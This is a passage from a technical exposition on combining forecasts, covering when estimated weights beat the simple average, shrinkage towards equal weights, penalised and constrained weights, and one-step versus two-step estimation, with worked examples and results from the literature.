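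Huang and colleagues illustrate the test with two unbiased judges whose errors have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 0.4. With ten simulated judgments from each, the p-value was 0.343, so the simple average was retained. Yet the break-even rule strongly favours regression, because equal weights have an expected squared error of 1.45, compared with about 1.05 for regression weights estimated from ten periods. The rule is calculated from the true covariance matrix, whereas the test is based only on the sample and keeps the simple average unless there is strong evidence for the weighted one.

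They also compared the test with cross-validation in simulations with five judges, where equal weights were truly best in half of the trials. When the alternative was estimated optimal weights, the test rejected the simple average in 10.9% of the cases where the average did better on new data, compared with 17.1% for cross-validation. It chose the estimated weights in 91.4% of the cases where they did better, compared with 80.2% for cross-validation.

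These rates cover records of 32 to 256 judgments. For the shortest records, the pooled results for estimated optimal weights and three other methods were more mixed. The test made fewer false rejections than cross-validation (7.5% vs. 20.2%), but it also found fewer of the cases where weighting helped (52.8% vs. 62.5%). The simulated errors were normally distributed, which the test assumes but cross-validation does not.

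Using data from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, Huang and colleagues found that about 32 judgments per forecaster were enough to trust estimated optimal weights for inflation, and 48 were usually enough for unemployment. These numbers are surprisingly low, because at these sample sizes the break-even rule would require gains of about 36% of V* for inflation, with nine forecasters, and 18% for unemployment, with eight. Some of the gain may come from bias, because the weights account for forecasters who are persistently too high or too low.

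The design of the comparison probably helped as well. They assigned judgments to the training and test data at random, so the weights could draw on errors made after the forecasts being tested. The more than 200 forecasts per person came from only eighteen years, so many must concern overlapping periods. The test data therefore resembled the training data much more closely than future data would resemble past data, and a forecaster working in real time would probably need a longer record.

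### The case for each choice

The best argument for regression weights is that an analyst can limit their average loss as a share of V* in advance, whatever Σ is, if the assumptions behind the formula for C hold. The loss from equal weights has no comparable limit; it could be 1% or 50%, and collecting more periods of data doesn't reduce it. When the covariance in the two-forecast example is 1.1, equal weights are so far from the best ones that regression does better on average from the seventh period onwards.

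Equal weights are most attractive when the record is short, there are many forecasts, and there is no reason to expect large differences between them. They also do not depend on past errors, so a change in the error covariance matrix Σ between the past and the future does not alter the weights.

Fixed weights have another advantage over picking a single forecaster. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a lower expected squared error than the judgment of one member drawn at random. The draw may favour the more skilled members. They show that some set of weights chosen in advance always makes the crowd at least as accurate as the draw, even if the members are biased and their errors are correlated. The probabilities of the draw are one such set, because the square of the weighted average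 error is never larger than the weighted average of the squared errors.

In the example, drawing the better forecast with probability 0.9 gives an expected squared error of 1.044, while combining the two forecasts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.932. This result is about prediction error and requires no past data. But it compares a combination with a randomly chosen forecast, so it doesn't show whether fixed or regression weights are better.

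Fixed weights can be unequal. An analyst may know that one forecaster sees more recent data, or that one opinion poll interviewed twice as many people as another. If sampling error were the only source of error in the polls, the best weights would be two thirds for the larger poll and one third for the smaller, and the analyst could calculate them from the sample sizes without a record of past errors. Weights chosen after looking at past errors have sampling error, even if the analyst rounds them and describes them as a judgment.

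An analyst who knows only which forecast is better can choose fixed weights that regression needs a long record to beat. In the example with a covariance of 0.6, putting a weight of 0.6 on the better forecast and 0.4 on the other gives a squared error only 0.007 above V*. Regression weights need 120 periods to do better than this on average, but only 25 to do better than equal weights. If the analyst picks the wrong forecast and so reverses the weights, regression does better on average from the twelfth period.

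## Weights between the estimated and the equal

An analyst does not have to choose between regression weights and equal weights. Moving the regression weights ŵ part of the way towards equality gives

(1 − λ)ŵ + λ/K,

where λ is the shrinkage level. Setting λ to 0 leaves the regression weights as they are, and setting it to 1 makes all the weights equal.

The distance of these weights from w* is λ times the distance of equal weights plus 1 − λ times the distance of regression weights. If ŵ is unbiased and independent of the new errors, the cross product averages zero, and the expected squared error exceeds V* by

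λ²G + (1 − λ)²C.

The derivative is zero when λG = (1 − λ)C. The best shrinkage level and the excess error that remains are therefore

λ = C/(G + C) and GC/(G + C).

This excess is smaller than both G and C, so the best compromise has a lower expected squared error than either regression weights or equal weights. The table gives the results for the two forecasts with variances 1 and 1.44 and covariance 0.6.

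| Past periods | Best λ | Best compromise | Regression weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.910 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.893 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.910 |

The compromise helps most near the break-even record length, where G and C are equal. There the best λ is one half, and the excess error is half of what either extreme would give. If T₀ is the break-even length, then

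λ = (T₀ − K)/((T₀ − K) + (T − K)),

so the best λ falls slowly as the record grows. Blanc observes that preferring a shrinkage level of 20% to one of 30% takes many more observations than preferring 70% to 80%. By this formula, the example needs 69 periods in one case and 10 in the other.

A small error in λ does little harm, because it raises the excess by (G + C) times the square of the error. At T = 20, any λ between 0.11 and 1 gives a lower expected error than both extremes. Even a λ of one half, chosen without looking at the data, does better than both extremes whenever the larger of G and C is less than three times the smaller. In the example, this condition holds for every record of 10 to 68 periods.

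### Estimating the shrinkage level

But the best λ depends on G, which is unknown. A sample that exaggerates the difference between the forecasts produces both an extreme weight and too little shrinkage. In the earlier sample of twenty periods that gave the first forecast a weight of 0.9, the bias-corrected estimate of the gain was 0.118, three times the true value. The formula then gives a λ of 0.28 instead of 0.55. This shrinks the weight to 0.79, with a conditional squared error of 0.886, which is still better than equal weights. The right λ would have shrunk it to 0.68, almost exactly w*.

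With four or more forecasts, an estimated λ can nevertheless guarantee an improvement on regression weights. Frahm and Memmel divide the in-sample gain over equal weights by the in-sample squared error of regression weights. Calling this ratio ĝ, they set

λ̂ = (K − 3)/((T − K + 2)ĝ).

They prove that this choice gives a lower expected squared error than regression weights for every Σ, if the errors are normal and independent over time and T is at least K + 2. Capping λ̂ at 1 lowers the error further. The result extends Stein's 1956 discovery that shrinking three or more estimated averages towards a fixed point reduces their total expected squared error. With many forecasts and a long record, λ̂ is close to 1/F, where F is the statistic for testing equal weights.

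Frahm and Memmel advise using regression weights when there are only two or three forecasts, because their proof does not cover those cases. The success of λ = ½ in the two-forecast example suggests that this is a weak reason to avoid shrinkage altogether.

The capped compromise is not guaranteed to do better than equal weights. With ten forecasts, twenty periods and a gain of 21% of V*, the error variance exceeds V* by an average of 100% with regression weights, 43% with the capped compromise and 21% with equal weights. An analyst who knew G would set λ at 0.83 and reduce the excess to 17%, so the compromise does worse than equal weights here because λ has to be estimated.

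The next table shows how large the gain must be, as a share of V*, before each method beats equal weights. The figures for the compromise come from Frahm and Memmel's simulations. The figures for regression weights follow from (K − 1)/(T − K − 1), because the regression subtracts the average errors.

| Forecasts | Past periods | Regression weights | Compromise with estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
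| 5 | 24 | 22% | 16% |
| 5 | 60 | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 24 | 69% | 40% |
| 10 | 60 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 120 | 71% | 21% |

Shrinkage makes past errors worth using at smaller gains, especially with many forecasts, but a short record can still be too short.

When K and T are both large, the estimated λ converges, but not to the best value. If T is twice K and the gain is half of V*, Frahm and Memmel's λ̂ approaches 0.50, whereas C/(G + C) is 0.67. The excess error is then 37.5% of V* rather than 33.3%. *Estimation of the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio in High Dimensions* (2014) instead chooses the λ that minimises the portfolio's variance on new data, which depends on how much riskier the fixed target portfolio is than the best one.

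Many analysts choose λ by cross-validation, picking the level with the lowest average error on held-out parts of the record. Wachslander (2025), in *Analyzing and Correcting Biased Machine Learning-Based Tuning of Weight Shrinkage*, finds that this level is generally too high or too low, depending on factors such as the number of forecasters, the correlations of their errors and the length of the record. A model trained to predict this bias improved accuracy on a range of synthetic data.

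Part of the bias arises because cross-validation fits the weights to a shorter record than the analyst will finally use, which favours too much shrinkage. Splitting twenty periods in half, for instance, means tuning λ for ten periods, where the best level in the example is 0.74 instead of 0.55. When equal weights are exactly best, the bias is towards too little shrinkage, because the right λ is 1 and, if λ can't exceed 1, every tuning error reduces it.

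### Priors, formulas and validation data

A Bayesian analyst can express a preference for equal weights as a prior, a probability distribution for w* chosen before seeing the data. In *The use of prior information in forecast combination* (1990), Diebold and Pauly centred the prior on equal weights and used the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error of the weights given the prior and the data. Their method ranges from least-squares weights at one extreme to the simple average at the other.

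According to Diebold and Shin, Diebold and Pauly used Zellner's g-prior and estimated its spread from the data. The g-prior's covariance matrix is g times that of the least-squares sampling errors. The posterior mean therefore moves every weight the same fraction of the way to equality, with λ = 1/(1 + g). Under this prior, the expected gain is g times the loss from sampling error in the weights, so the formula for λ is again C/(G + C), with the expected gain in place of the true one. Choosing g means guessing the ratio of the gain to that loss.

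Blanc and Setzer (2020), in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, minimise the expected squared error of the combined forecast directly. The version in Blanc's thesis allows Σ to change between the past and the future. If Σ is stable, the long expression for the best level reduces to C/(G + C). Blanc writes that no compact formula exists for two forecasts, but for a stable Σ there is one:

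λ = 1/(1 + (T − 3)G/V*).

The only remaining difficulty is, again, estimating G/V*. Blanc and Setzer found that the usual assumptions about the errors probably fail in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their method improved on both equal and regression weights when the assumptions held, for instance after they standardised the data used to estimate the weights.

Feng and colleagues fit the weights to a training period and then choose the λ between 0 and 1 that minimises the squared error in a later validation period. This avoids having to derive how much error estimating the weights adds. They express the validation error as the weighted average of the individual squared errors minus a term for how much the forecasts disagree. For weights that sum to one, this equals w'Σ̂w.

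Their solution for λ is also the Bates and Granger formula for two forecasts, applied to the simple average and the fitted combination. The second stage therefore estimates only λ, from the errors on observations that were not used to fit the weights. This removes the in-sample comparison's bias toward the fitted combination, but leaves each stage with fewer observations.

Feng and colleagues applied two-stage shrinkage to the 13 forecasts of US stock returns described earlier. One month ahead, it reduced squared error relative to the historical mean by up to 5.41%, depending on how they split the sample. Equal weights and fitted weights both did worse than the historical mean. That is possible because squared error is a U-shaped function of λ and can have its minimum between the two extremes. No method dominated at three and six months. At 12 and 24 months, Blanc and Setzer's method and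 fitted weights based on more recent errors did better than two-stage shrinkage. With the data updated to December 2024, two-stage shrinkage still did best one month ahead, but the gains were generally smaller.

### Penalising distance from equality

Instead of fitting weights and then shrinking them, one can add a penalty to the least-squares problem. Diebold and Shin's *egalitarian ridge* minimises the sum of squared past errors plus

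γ((w₁ − 1/K)² + (w₂ − 1/K)² + …),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. For two forecasts with weights that sum to one, the solution is the compromise above with

λ = 2γ/(S + 2γ),

where S is the sum of the squared past differences between the forecasts. In the example, S averages 24.8 over twenty periods, so a γ of about 15 gives the best λ of 0.55. For a given γ, the weights move further towards equality in samples where the forecasts have hardly disagreed, which is where regression weights are least reliable.

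The *lasso* penalises absolute values instead of squares, which can set some of the penalised quantities to exactly zero. An ordinary lasso penalises the weights, so it drops some forecasts and shrinks the rest towards zero. The *egalitarian lasso* penalises deviations from 1/K, so it sets some weights to exactly 1/K but does not tend to drop forecasts.

Diebold and Shin wanted to drop some forecasts and shrink the weights on the rest towards equality. Their *partially egalitarian lasso* penalises both the absolute weights and the deviations of the remaining weights from their simple average. The combined objective jumps whenever a weight reaches zero, which makes it hard to minimise. They therefore used an ordinary lasso to select forecasts, then shrank the selected forecasts' weights towards equality in a separate step.

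They tested these methods on euro-area GDP growth forecasts from 23 respondents to the European Central Bank's survey. They estimated the weights from at most the previous twenty quarters, too few for ordinary least squares with 23 forecasts. For each method, they report the root mean squared error over 65 quarters, using the penalty that turned out to give the lowest error.

| Method | Root mean squared error |
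|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.50 |
| Ridge | 1.51 |
| Lasso | 1.52 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.50 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 1.50 |
| Partially egalitarian lasso | 1.40 |
| Best individual forecaster | 1.40 |

Egalitarian ridge and egalitarian lasso matched the simple average because their best penalties were so strong that they reproduced it. Even with hindsight, shrinking the weights only part of the way to equality did not help when all 23 forecasters were kept. The partially egalitarian lasso did better by keeping about three forecasters per quarter and, in effect, averaging them, but its advantage over the simple average was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

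Some of that advantage came from hindsight. When Diebold and Shin used the lasso to pick three forecasters each quarter, without choosing the penalty in retrospect, the error of their average was 1.45. Averaging the three forecasters with the best individual records over the previous twenty quarters gave 1.41. In principle, the lasso selects better because it accounts for what each forecaster adds to the others. In 25 of the 65 quarters in the hindsight exercise, it selected the forecaster ranked 22nd out of 23. But measuring what each forecaster adds requires estimating the covariances, and twenty quarters provide little data for 23 forecasters.

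*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) applies the egalitarian penalty to forecasts that have to add up, such as regional sales and their national total. Each series has a direct forecast and several indirect ones implied by the other series, and the penalty shrinks the weights on these forecasts towards equality.

### Shrinking the covariance matrix

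Shrinking the estimated covariance matrix is another way to stabilise the weights. The analyst replaces Σ̂ with

(1 − α)Σ̂ + αM,

where M is a simpler matrix and α is the level of shrinkage, and then computes the weights as usual. A common choice for M has equal variances and no covariances. This method can work even when there are more forecasts than past periods, in which case Σ̂ has no inverse.

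Formulas give the α that brings the shrunken matrix closest to Σ on average. In *On Optimal Covariance Matrix Shrinkage Levels in Forecast Combination*, Setzer and Fuchs (2026) show with synthetic errors that this α generally does not give the weights with the lowest squared error. They recommend changing the criterion for α or tuning α by machine learning.

The two-forecast example shows how large the difference can be. Here M has both variances equal to 1.22, their true average, and T is 20. The α that minimises the expected squared distance between the entries of the shrunken matrix and those of Σ is V/(V + D), where V is the total sampling variance of the entries of Σ̂ and D is the squared distance between M and Σ. The implied λ in the table is how far this α would move the best weights towards equality if Σ̂ equalled Σ.

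| Covariance of the errors | α closest to Σ | Implied λ | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

With the lower covariance, the two criteria happen to agree. With the higher one, a small change in the matrix changes the weights a lot. Lowering the covariance makes the forecasts look much less alike, so the weight on the first forecast drops from 1.42 to 0.78. The resulting bias alone adds 0.098 to the squared error, more than the 0.053 that estimation error adds with regression weights.

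A target that keeps the shared part of the errors avoids much of this problem. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* shrinks towards a matrix with one common factor, which allows the errors to remain correlated. *Machine-Learning-Based Determination of Steinian Shrinkage Targets and Levels in Forecast Combination* (Fuchs and Setzer, 2025) uses machine learning to choose both the target and how far to shrink towards it.

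Frahm and Memmel point out that shrinking the weights is a way of shrinking the inverse of Σ̂, rather than Σ̂ itself. The two kinds of shrinkage can also be combined. *Two is better than one*, a paper on minimum-variance portfolios, first stabilises the covariance matrix and then moves the resulting weights towards a fixed target. It chooses both levels of shrinkage to minimise the variance on new data, so the stabilised matrix does not have to be close to Σ entry by entry.

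### Constraints as shrinkage

Constraining the weights also reduces sampling error but risks bias. Zou and colleagues compare five options: no constraint, weights that sum to one, weights between zero and one, weights that meet both of these conditions, and weights whose squares sum to one. Most studies impose both conditions, which equal weights and inverse-variance weights satisfy automatically. Analysts use the constraint on squares mainly with methods based on eigenvectors. It does not pull the weights towards equality, because the squares of K equal weights sum to 1/K rather than one.

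Making the weights sum to one leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate in the regression without an intercept. If the outcome and the forecasts have mean zero, are jointly normal and are independent over time, dropping this constraint reduces the expected squared error only if it lowers the smallest attainable squared error by a fraction greater than 1/(T − K), which is 5.6% for two forecasts (K = 2) and twenty periods (T = 20). The constraint does more harm than good when forecasters hold separate pieces of information. In the earlier example, it raised the smallest attainable squared error from 1 to 1.5.

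Ruling out negative weights is closer to shrinking Σ̂. Zou and colleagues use Jagannathan and Ma's result that the constrained weights are also the unconstrained weights for an altered covariance matrix. The alteration lowers the variance and covariances of any forecast that would otherwise have a negative weight. For the two forecasts with covariance 1.1, it lowers the covariance to 1 and the second variance from 1.44 to 1.24, which makes the second forecast's weight zero. The constraint helps when the estimated covariances are too high by chance, but not when they are right.

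Radchenko and colleagues explain that a negative weight lets the combined forecast lie outside the range of the individual forecasts, which is useful when they tend to miss on the same side. If two forecasts of growth are 2% and 3%, and their best weights are 1.42 and −0.42, the combined forecast is about 1.6%. The less accurate forecast tends to miss in the same direction by more, so the gap between the two indicates how far to correct the better one. But when the forecasts are nearly alike, a tiny change in either variance can turn a large positive weight into a large negative one.

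The next table compares regression weights with weights trimmed to lie between zero and one. The last column gives the best compromise with equal weights, which an analyst could find only by knowing G.

| Covariance | Past periods | Regression weights | Trimmed weights | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.893 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.883 |
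| 1.1 | 10 | 1.078 | 1.038 | 1.033 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 1.012 | 1.015 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 50 | 0.978 | 1.003 | 0.977 |

With a covariance of 0.6, both best weights are positive, so trimming can only bring the estimates closer to them. With a covariance of 1.1, the best weights that trimming allows are 1 and 0, which give a squared error 0.042 above V*. Trimming still helps at ten periods because the untrimmed weights are erratic, but by twenty periods it adds slightly more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance. Any constraint that excludes w* eventually has the same effect, because the bias remains however long the record is, while the sampling error it removes shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

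Radchenko and colleagues therefore treat the lower limit on the weights as a number to tune. Of the five versions of trimming they study, three trim the weights after estimating them and two impose the limit during estimation, one of them by restricting the sum of the absolute weights. In their simulations, zero was rarely the best limit. In the European Central Bank's survey, allowing slightly negative weights could reduce errors by more than 10% compared with trimming at zero. Compared with equal weights, the best limit could reduce errors by over a fifth for unemployment, as much as a fifth for GDP growth and over a tenth for inflation. Like λ, however, the limit has to be chosen from past data, and a short record may not contain enough information to choose it well.

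## When the forecasts come from estimated models

So far we have taken the individual forecasts as given, like survey responses. But analysts often produce them by fitting statistical models to past data. The combined forecast is then subject to sampling error in the models' parameters as well as in the weights.

Most analysts first fit each model separately, choosing the parameters that make it most accurate on past data. They then hold those parameters fixed and choose the weights that make the combination most accurate, often on the same data.

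Using the same data to estimate both the models and the weights favours models with more parameters, because they fit the past better. If one linear regression contains all the variables of another, least squares gives the larger regression a weight of exactly one, even if its extra variables are useless. Analysts can avoid this by fitting the weights to forecasts that the models made before the outcomes were known, but this leaves fewer observations for estimating the weights.

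### Errors in the models and errors in the weights

In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke and co-authors study how much the accuracy of a two-step combination varies from one sample to another. They find that, to first order, all of this variation comes from estimating the models' parameters and none from estimating the weights. They contrast this with Claeskens and colleagues' finding that estimating the weights biases the combination and makes it more variable.

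An earlier example helps to show whether the two results conflict. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where all three terms are independent with a variance of 1. One model uses only x₁ and the other only x₂. If b₁ and b₂ are the models' slopes and w is the weight on the first forecast, the combination's expected squared error is

(1 − wb₁)² + (1 − (1 − w)b₂)² + 1.

With unlimited data, both slopes are 1, the best weights that sum to one are equal, and the squared error is 1.5. Moving w from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.0002, because the curve is flat at its minimum. Moving b₁ from 1 to 1.01 lowers the squared error by 0.005, a change 25 times as large. A slope of 1 is best for the first model on its own, but a steeper slope would be better in the combination, where the model gets only half the weight.

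Estimates from T periods typically have errors proportional to 1/√T. An estimation error in a model's slope changes the combination's squared forecast error roughly in proportion to its size, but an estimation error in the weight changes it in proportion to the square of its size, which is of order 1/T. When T is large, the effect of the weight's error is negligible by comparison, and a first-order analysis omits it.

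However, errors in the slopes are as likely to lower the squared error as to raise it, so their first-order effect averages to zero. The table gives approximate effects for T = 100.

| Source of error | Average addition to squared error | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of the two models | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 0.015 | 0.02 |

The slopes cause nearly all the variation between samples, but the weight adds more to the average over samples. The unconditional squared error is such an average, so the weight matters for it as much as before. The error added by estimation, C, is also of order 1/T. The two results concern effects of different sizes, so both can be right.

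The variation caused by the slopes also matters less for the choice between equal and fitted weights, because both combinations use the same fitted models. In the example, an inaccurate pair of slope estimates harms both combinations about equally, and equal weights keep their average advantage of 0.015.

Zischke and co-authors argue that their result supports fitted weights whenever the best weights are not equal. It does when the record is long enough, but a first-order analysis leaves out C, so it can't show how long that is.

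Their simulation used samples of 500 to 2,000 observations. One model predicted each value from the previous value and had a constant variance, while the other had a constant mean and a variance that depended on the last shock. Replacing the estimated weight with its large-sample value hardly changed the combination's average accuracy or how much that accuracy varied. This is expected because the formula for C implies that estimating one weight from 500 observations adds only 0.2% to squared error.

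The weight mattered more when it was fitted for accuracy in the lowest fifth of outcomes and the combination was then judged on the whole distribution. A second measure of accuracy is generally not flat at the weight that is best by the first, so errors in estimating that weight can have a first-order effect on the second measure.

### How long it takes to detect a gain

Frazier and colleagues instead attribute the puzzle to how researchers compare combinations. In the comparison they study, researchers estimate the models and weights on the first part of a record, then measure the losses of the equally weighted and fitted combinations on the rest. They divide the average difference in loss by its standard error. The null hypothesis is that equal weights are no worse than fitted ones, so researchers keep equal weights unless the evidence against them is strong.

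Such evidence takes a long time to collect, even if the forecasts are given and the best weights are known. Let h be the distance between the best weight and one half, z the gap between the two forecasts, and e the error of the best combination. In each period, the squared error of equal weights exceeds that of the best weights by

2hze + h²z²,

with the signs of h and z chosen to match. This difference averages G, but under normality its standard deviation is about 2√(V*G), which is much larger when G is small. Over N new periods, the test statistic therefore averages about ½√(NG/V*).

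For the two forecasts with variances 1 and 1.44 and covariance 0.6, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 250 new periods to detect the gain half the time. That is about ten times the break-even record of 25 periods, so a gain can be worth having long before a test is likely to confirm it.

Without a test, a short comparison can easily rank the combinations wrongly. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, simulated two forecasts for which the best weights lower the expected squared error by more than a tenth relative to equal weights. They compared the simple average with the known best weights, so estimation error did not affect the comparison. The next table shows how often the average had the lower measured squared error.

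| New periods | Share of samples in which the average looked better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32–37% |
| 20 | 13–17% |
| 50 | 4–5% |
| 100 | Under 1% |

Over five periods, the average looked better than the true model of the data in more than 40% of samples. But a longer comparison does not remove the error in estimated weights. When Chan and Pauwels estimated the weights from ten observations, the average still had the lower squared error in 15% of samples after 500 new periods.

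They suggest that measured squared error may be an inconsistent estimate of true squared error, meaning it need not approach the true value as data accumulate. But in their own simulation the wrong rankings disappear as the comparison gets longer, so the error there is ordinary sampling error. Sampling error affects both combinations, so it can hide a real advantage of the best weights, but it can't explain why equal weights would win most comparisons.

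### Low power in two-step comparisons

Frazier and colleagues reran the Smith and Wallis simulation with a range of best weights, using half of each sample for estimation and half for the test. When the best weight was 0.25 and the benchmark was 0.5, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. The result was similar for forecasts of a single value, scored by squared error, and for forecasts of a whole distribution, scored by the probability density they gave to the outcome.

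They also show that the test can distinguish two sets of weights in large samples only if the distance between them shrinks more slowly than T to the power −1/4. Halving the detectable distance would therefore take sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary test. If the weights are closer than this, the probability of rejection goes to zero, below the nominal 5%.

The proof shows that the average difference in loss becomes negligible relative to 1/√T. But it does not account for the individual differences in loss also becoming less variable as the weights get closer, which the formula 2√(V*G) implies. If researchers calculate the standard error from these individual differences, the test statistic depends on the distance between the weights times √N, and four times as much data is again enough to halve the detectable distance.

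How researchers calculate the standard error seems to matter a great deal in practice. In another simulation, Frazier and colleagues chose parameters that imply a best weight of about 0.42. The table gives their rejection rates for squared error. The adjusted test uses simulated critical values that allow for two-step estimation.

| Total observations | Standard test | Adjusted test |
|---|---|---|
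| 1,000 | 1.2% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 65% |

By a rough calculation, a test that computes its standard error from the differences in loss would reject in about 30% of samples of 5,000 observations, rather than 1%.

A forecaster would have lost little by keeping equal weights here, because the parameters imply that the best weight would gain only about 0.2% of V*. Estimation error from fitting the weight on the first 500 of 1,000 observations also added about 0.2% of V*, so the fitted combination was no more accurate on average than the simple average. A test therefore had no practical advantage to detect, even though the best weight differed from one half.

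Low power explains why researchers often fail to show that fitted weights are better, but not why equal weights so often have the lower measured error, which is the more surprising part of the puzzle.

### Fitting the models and weights together

Frazier et al. and Zischke et al. recommend a one-step procedure when it is feasible. The analyst chooses all the models' parameters and the weights together to make the combination as accurate as possible on past data.

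In the example with x₁ and x₂, one-step estimation with equal weights would double both slopes, so the combined forecast would be x₁ + x₂, as in the earlier regression with free slopes. With 100 periods of data, the expected squared errors, including estimation error, are about 1.02 for the one-step combination, 1.51 for equal weights on separately fitted models, and 1.53 for fitted weights on those models.

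The improvement comes from changing the models. A slope of 2 raises the first forecast's own squared error from 2 to 3. The weights are also not unique, since a weight of 0.25 with a slope of 4 gives the first variable the same influence as a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 2. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that one-step estimation can have several solutions but note that this does not matter if they all forecast equally well. But for linear models like these, one-step estimation is a regression of the outcome on both variables, so the analyst has replaced the combination with a larger model.

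Both papers prove that the one-step combination is more accurate in large samples, unless the two procedures arrive at the same parameters. Its accuracy also converges faster as the sample grows. At the joint optimum the loss has zero slope in every direction, so errors in the models' parameters, like errors in the weights, change the loss by order 1/T rather than 1/√T.

For an empirical test, Frazier and colleagues used daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They combined two models of changing volatility, fitted them to data from 1990–2004 and tested them on data from 2005–2019. Each period had almost 3,800 trading days. They measured accuracy by the average log score, where each score is the logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the actual return, so higher is better.

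| Combination | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Separate models, equal weights | 3.3481 |
| Separate models, fitted weights | 3.3459 |
| One-step estimation | 3.3596 |

The one-step combination was significantly better than the other two, with p-values below 0.0001. On geometric average, it gave the actual return a density about 1.2% higher than equal weights did. Frazier and colleagues describe these as scores on the training data, but fitted weights can't score lower than equal weights on the data used to fit them, so the figures presumably come from the test period.

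Zischke and co-authors found a larger difference with two deliberately simple models of the same index. For 2017–2021, the log score was 3.289 with one-step estimation and 3.186 with two steps. In the first half of 2020, when the pandemic made returns unusually volatile, the scores were 2.085 and 1.739.

The advantage of one-step estimation was less consistent for large losses. Two-step estimation did better over 2017–2021 for combinations fitted to the lowest tenth of returns and judged on the lowest fifth. One-step estimates could also be less stable. For combinations fitted to the lowest fifth, the 95% interval for the log score in early 2020 ran from 1.20 to 2.20 with one step and from 1.92 to 2.10 with two.

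### When one-step estimation is impossible

One-step estimation requires access to every model and its data, a common measure of accuracy, and a joint optimisation that may involve many parameters. It is impossible with survey forecasts. An analyst usually doesn't know how a professional forecaster produced an inflation forecast, and couldn't re-estimate the forecaster's judgment anyway. One-step estimation is also impossible with forecasts from an outside supplier who does not disclose the model.

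Surveys also count against two-step estimation as a general explanation of the puzzle, which is how Frazier and colleagues present it in a later version of their paper. The simple average held up well in Elliott and Liao's survey data too, even though the analysts fitted no forecasting models. The estimation cost C still arises in such data.

Frazier and colleagues discuss a similar objection about volatility forecasts. Clements and Vasnev found the puzzle in a model that combines averages of past volatility and has no obvious first step. Frazier and colleagues reply that volatility is itself estimated from returns within the day, so measuring it counts as the first step. This reply applies less easily to survey forecasts of published figures, because the analyst takes both the forecasts and the outcomes as given.

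Other remedies need only the forecasts. Lee and Lee (2025), in a paper also called *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, keep the simple average as a factor common to all the forecasts and look for further factors that add predictive information. They designed the method for cases with many forecasts and a short record.

### Combining a small model with a larger one

Even when an analyst controls the models, one-step estimation can do worse than combining separate forecasts. *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) studies a small model and a larger one that adds variables to it. The larger model is correct, but the extra variables have only a weak effect, so estimating their coefficients may add more error than it removes.

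Call the squared error from leaving out the extra variables the signal, and the squared error from estimating their coefficients the noise. The best weight on the small model is

1/(1 + signal/noise).

This has the same form as the best shrinkage level C/(G + C), with the signal in place of G and the noise in place of C. If the signal equals the noise, the models are equally accurate and the best weight is one half.

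For example, suppose a large model includes a variable that a small model omits. The variable and the unpredictable part of the outcome each have a variance of 1, and the variable's coefficient is 0.1. Omitting the variable adds 0.01 to the small model's squared error. With 100 observations, estimating the coefficient adds about the same amount to the large model's, while averaging the two forecasts adds only about 0.005. With 400 observations, the error from estimating the coefficient falls to about 0.0025, and the best weight on the small model falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Equal weights are best at 100 observations only because the large model is still imprecise.

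One-step estimation would miss this benefit, because any weighted average of the two models is a linear function of the large model's variables, so joint least squares gives the large model. The large-sample theorem of Frazier and colleagues does not cover this case, because with unlimited data the two-step procedure also puts all the weight on the large model.

Clark and McCracken simulated US inflation, using an autoregression as the small model. In one experiment, the larger model added five variables, and the signal initially equaled the noise. For forecasts one quarter ahead, with at least 80 quarters for estimation, the known best weight and the simple average both reduced squared error by 2.6% relative to the autoregression, while an estimated weight reduced it by 1.8%. The estimated weight did better than the average when the extra variables were the output gap and food and energy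 prices, with coefficients as large as in the actual data. It reduced squared error a year ahead by 27.5%, compared with 23.3% for the average.

They then forecast actual US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, from 1985 to 2006. Across six sets of extra variables and two horizons, the large model had a higher squared error than the autoregression in six of the twelve cases. At least one of their combinations beat the autoregression in all twelve, and the simple average was often the best forecast.

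The large model, with its five extra variables, forecast no better than the autoregression a year ahead, but combining the two with an estimated weight reduced squared error by 17%. Joint estimation would not have achieved that reduction, even though the analyst had full access to both models.

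## When errors change over time or can be predicted

The formula for the estimation cost C assumes that new errors behave like past ones. Suppose instead that the error covariance matrix changes from Σ to Σ̃ after the analyst has estimated the weights. The best weights are then w̃, with squared error Ṽ, but regression weights still average w*, the best weights for the old matrix. If they are independent of the new errors, their unconditional squared error is

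Ṽ + (w* − w̃)'Σ̃(w* − w̃) + tr(Σ_ww Σ̃).

The middle term is the loss from aiming at outdated weights. A longer record from before the change reduces only the last term.

In the two-forecast example, if the variances of 1 and 1.44 swap while the covariance stays at 0.6, the best weight on the first forecast falls from 0.677 to 0.323.

| Combination | Squared error before the swap | Squared error after the swap |
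|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.910 | 0.910 |
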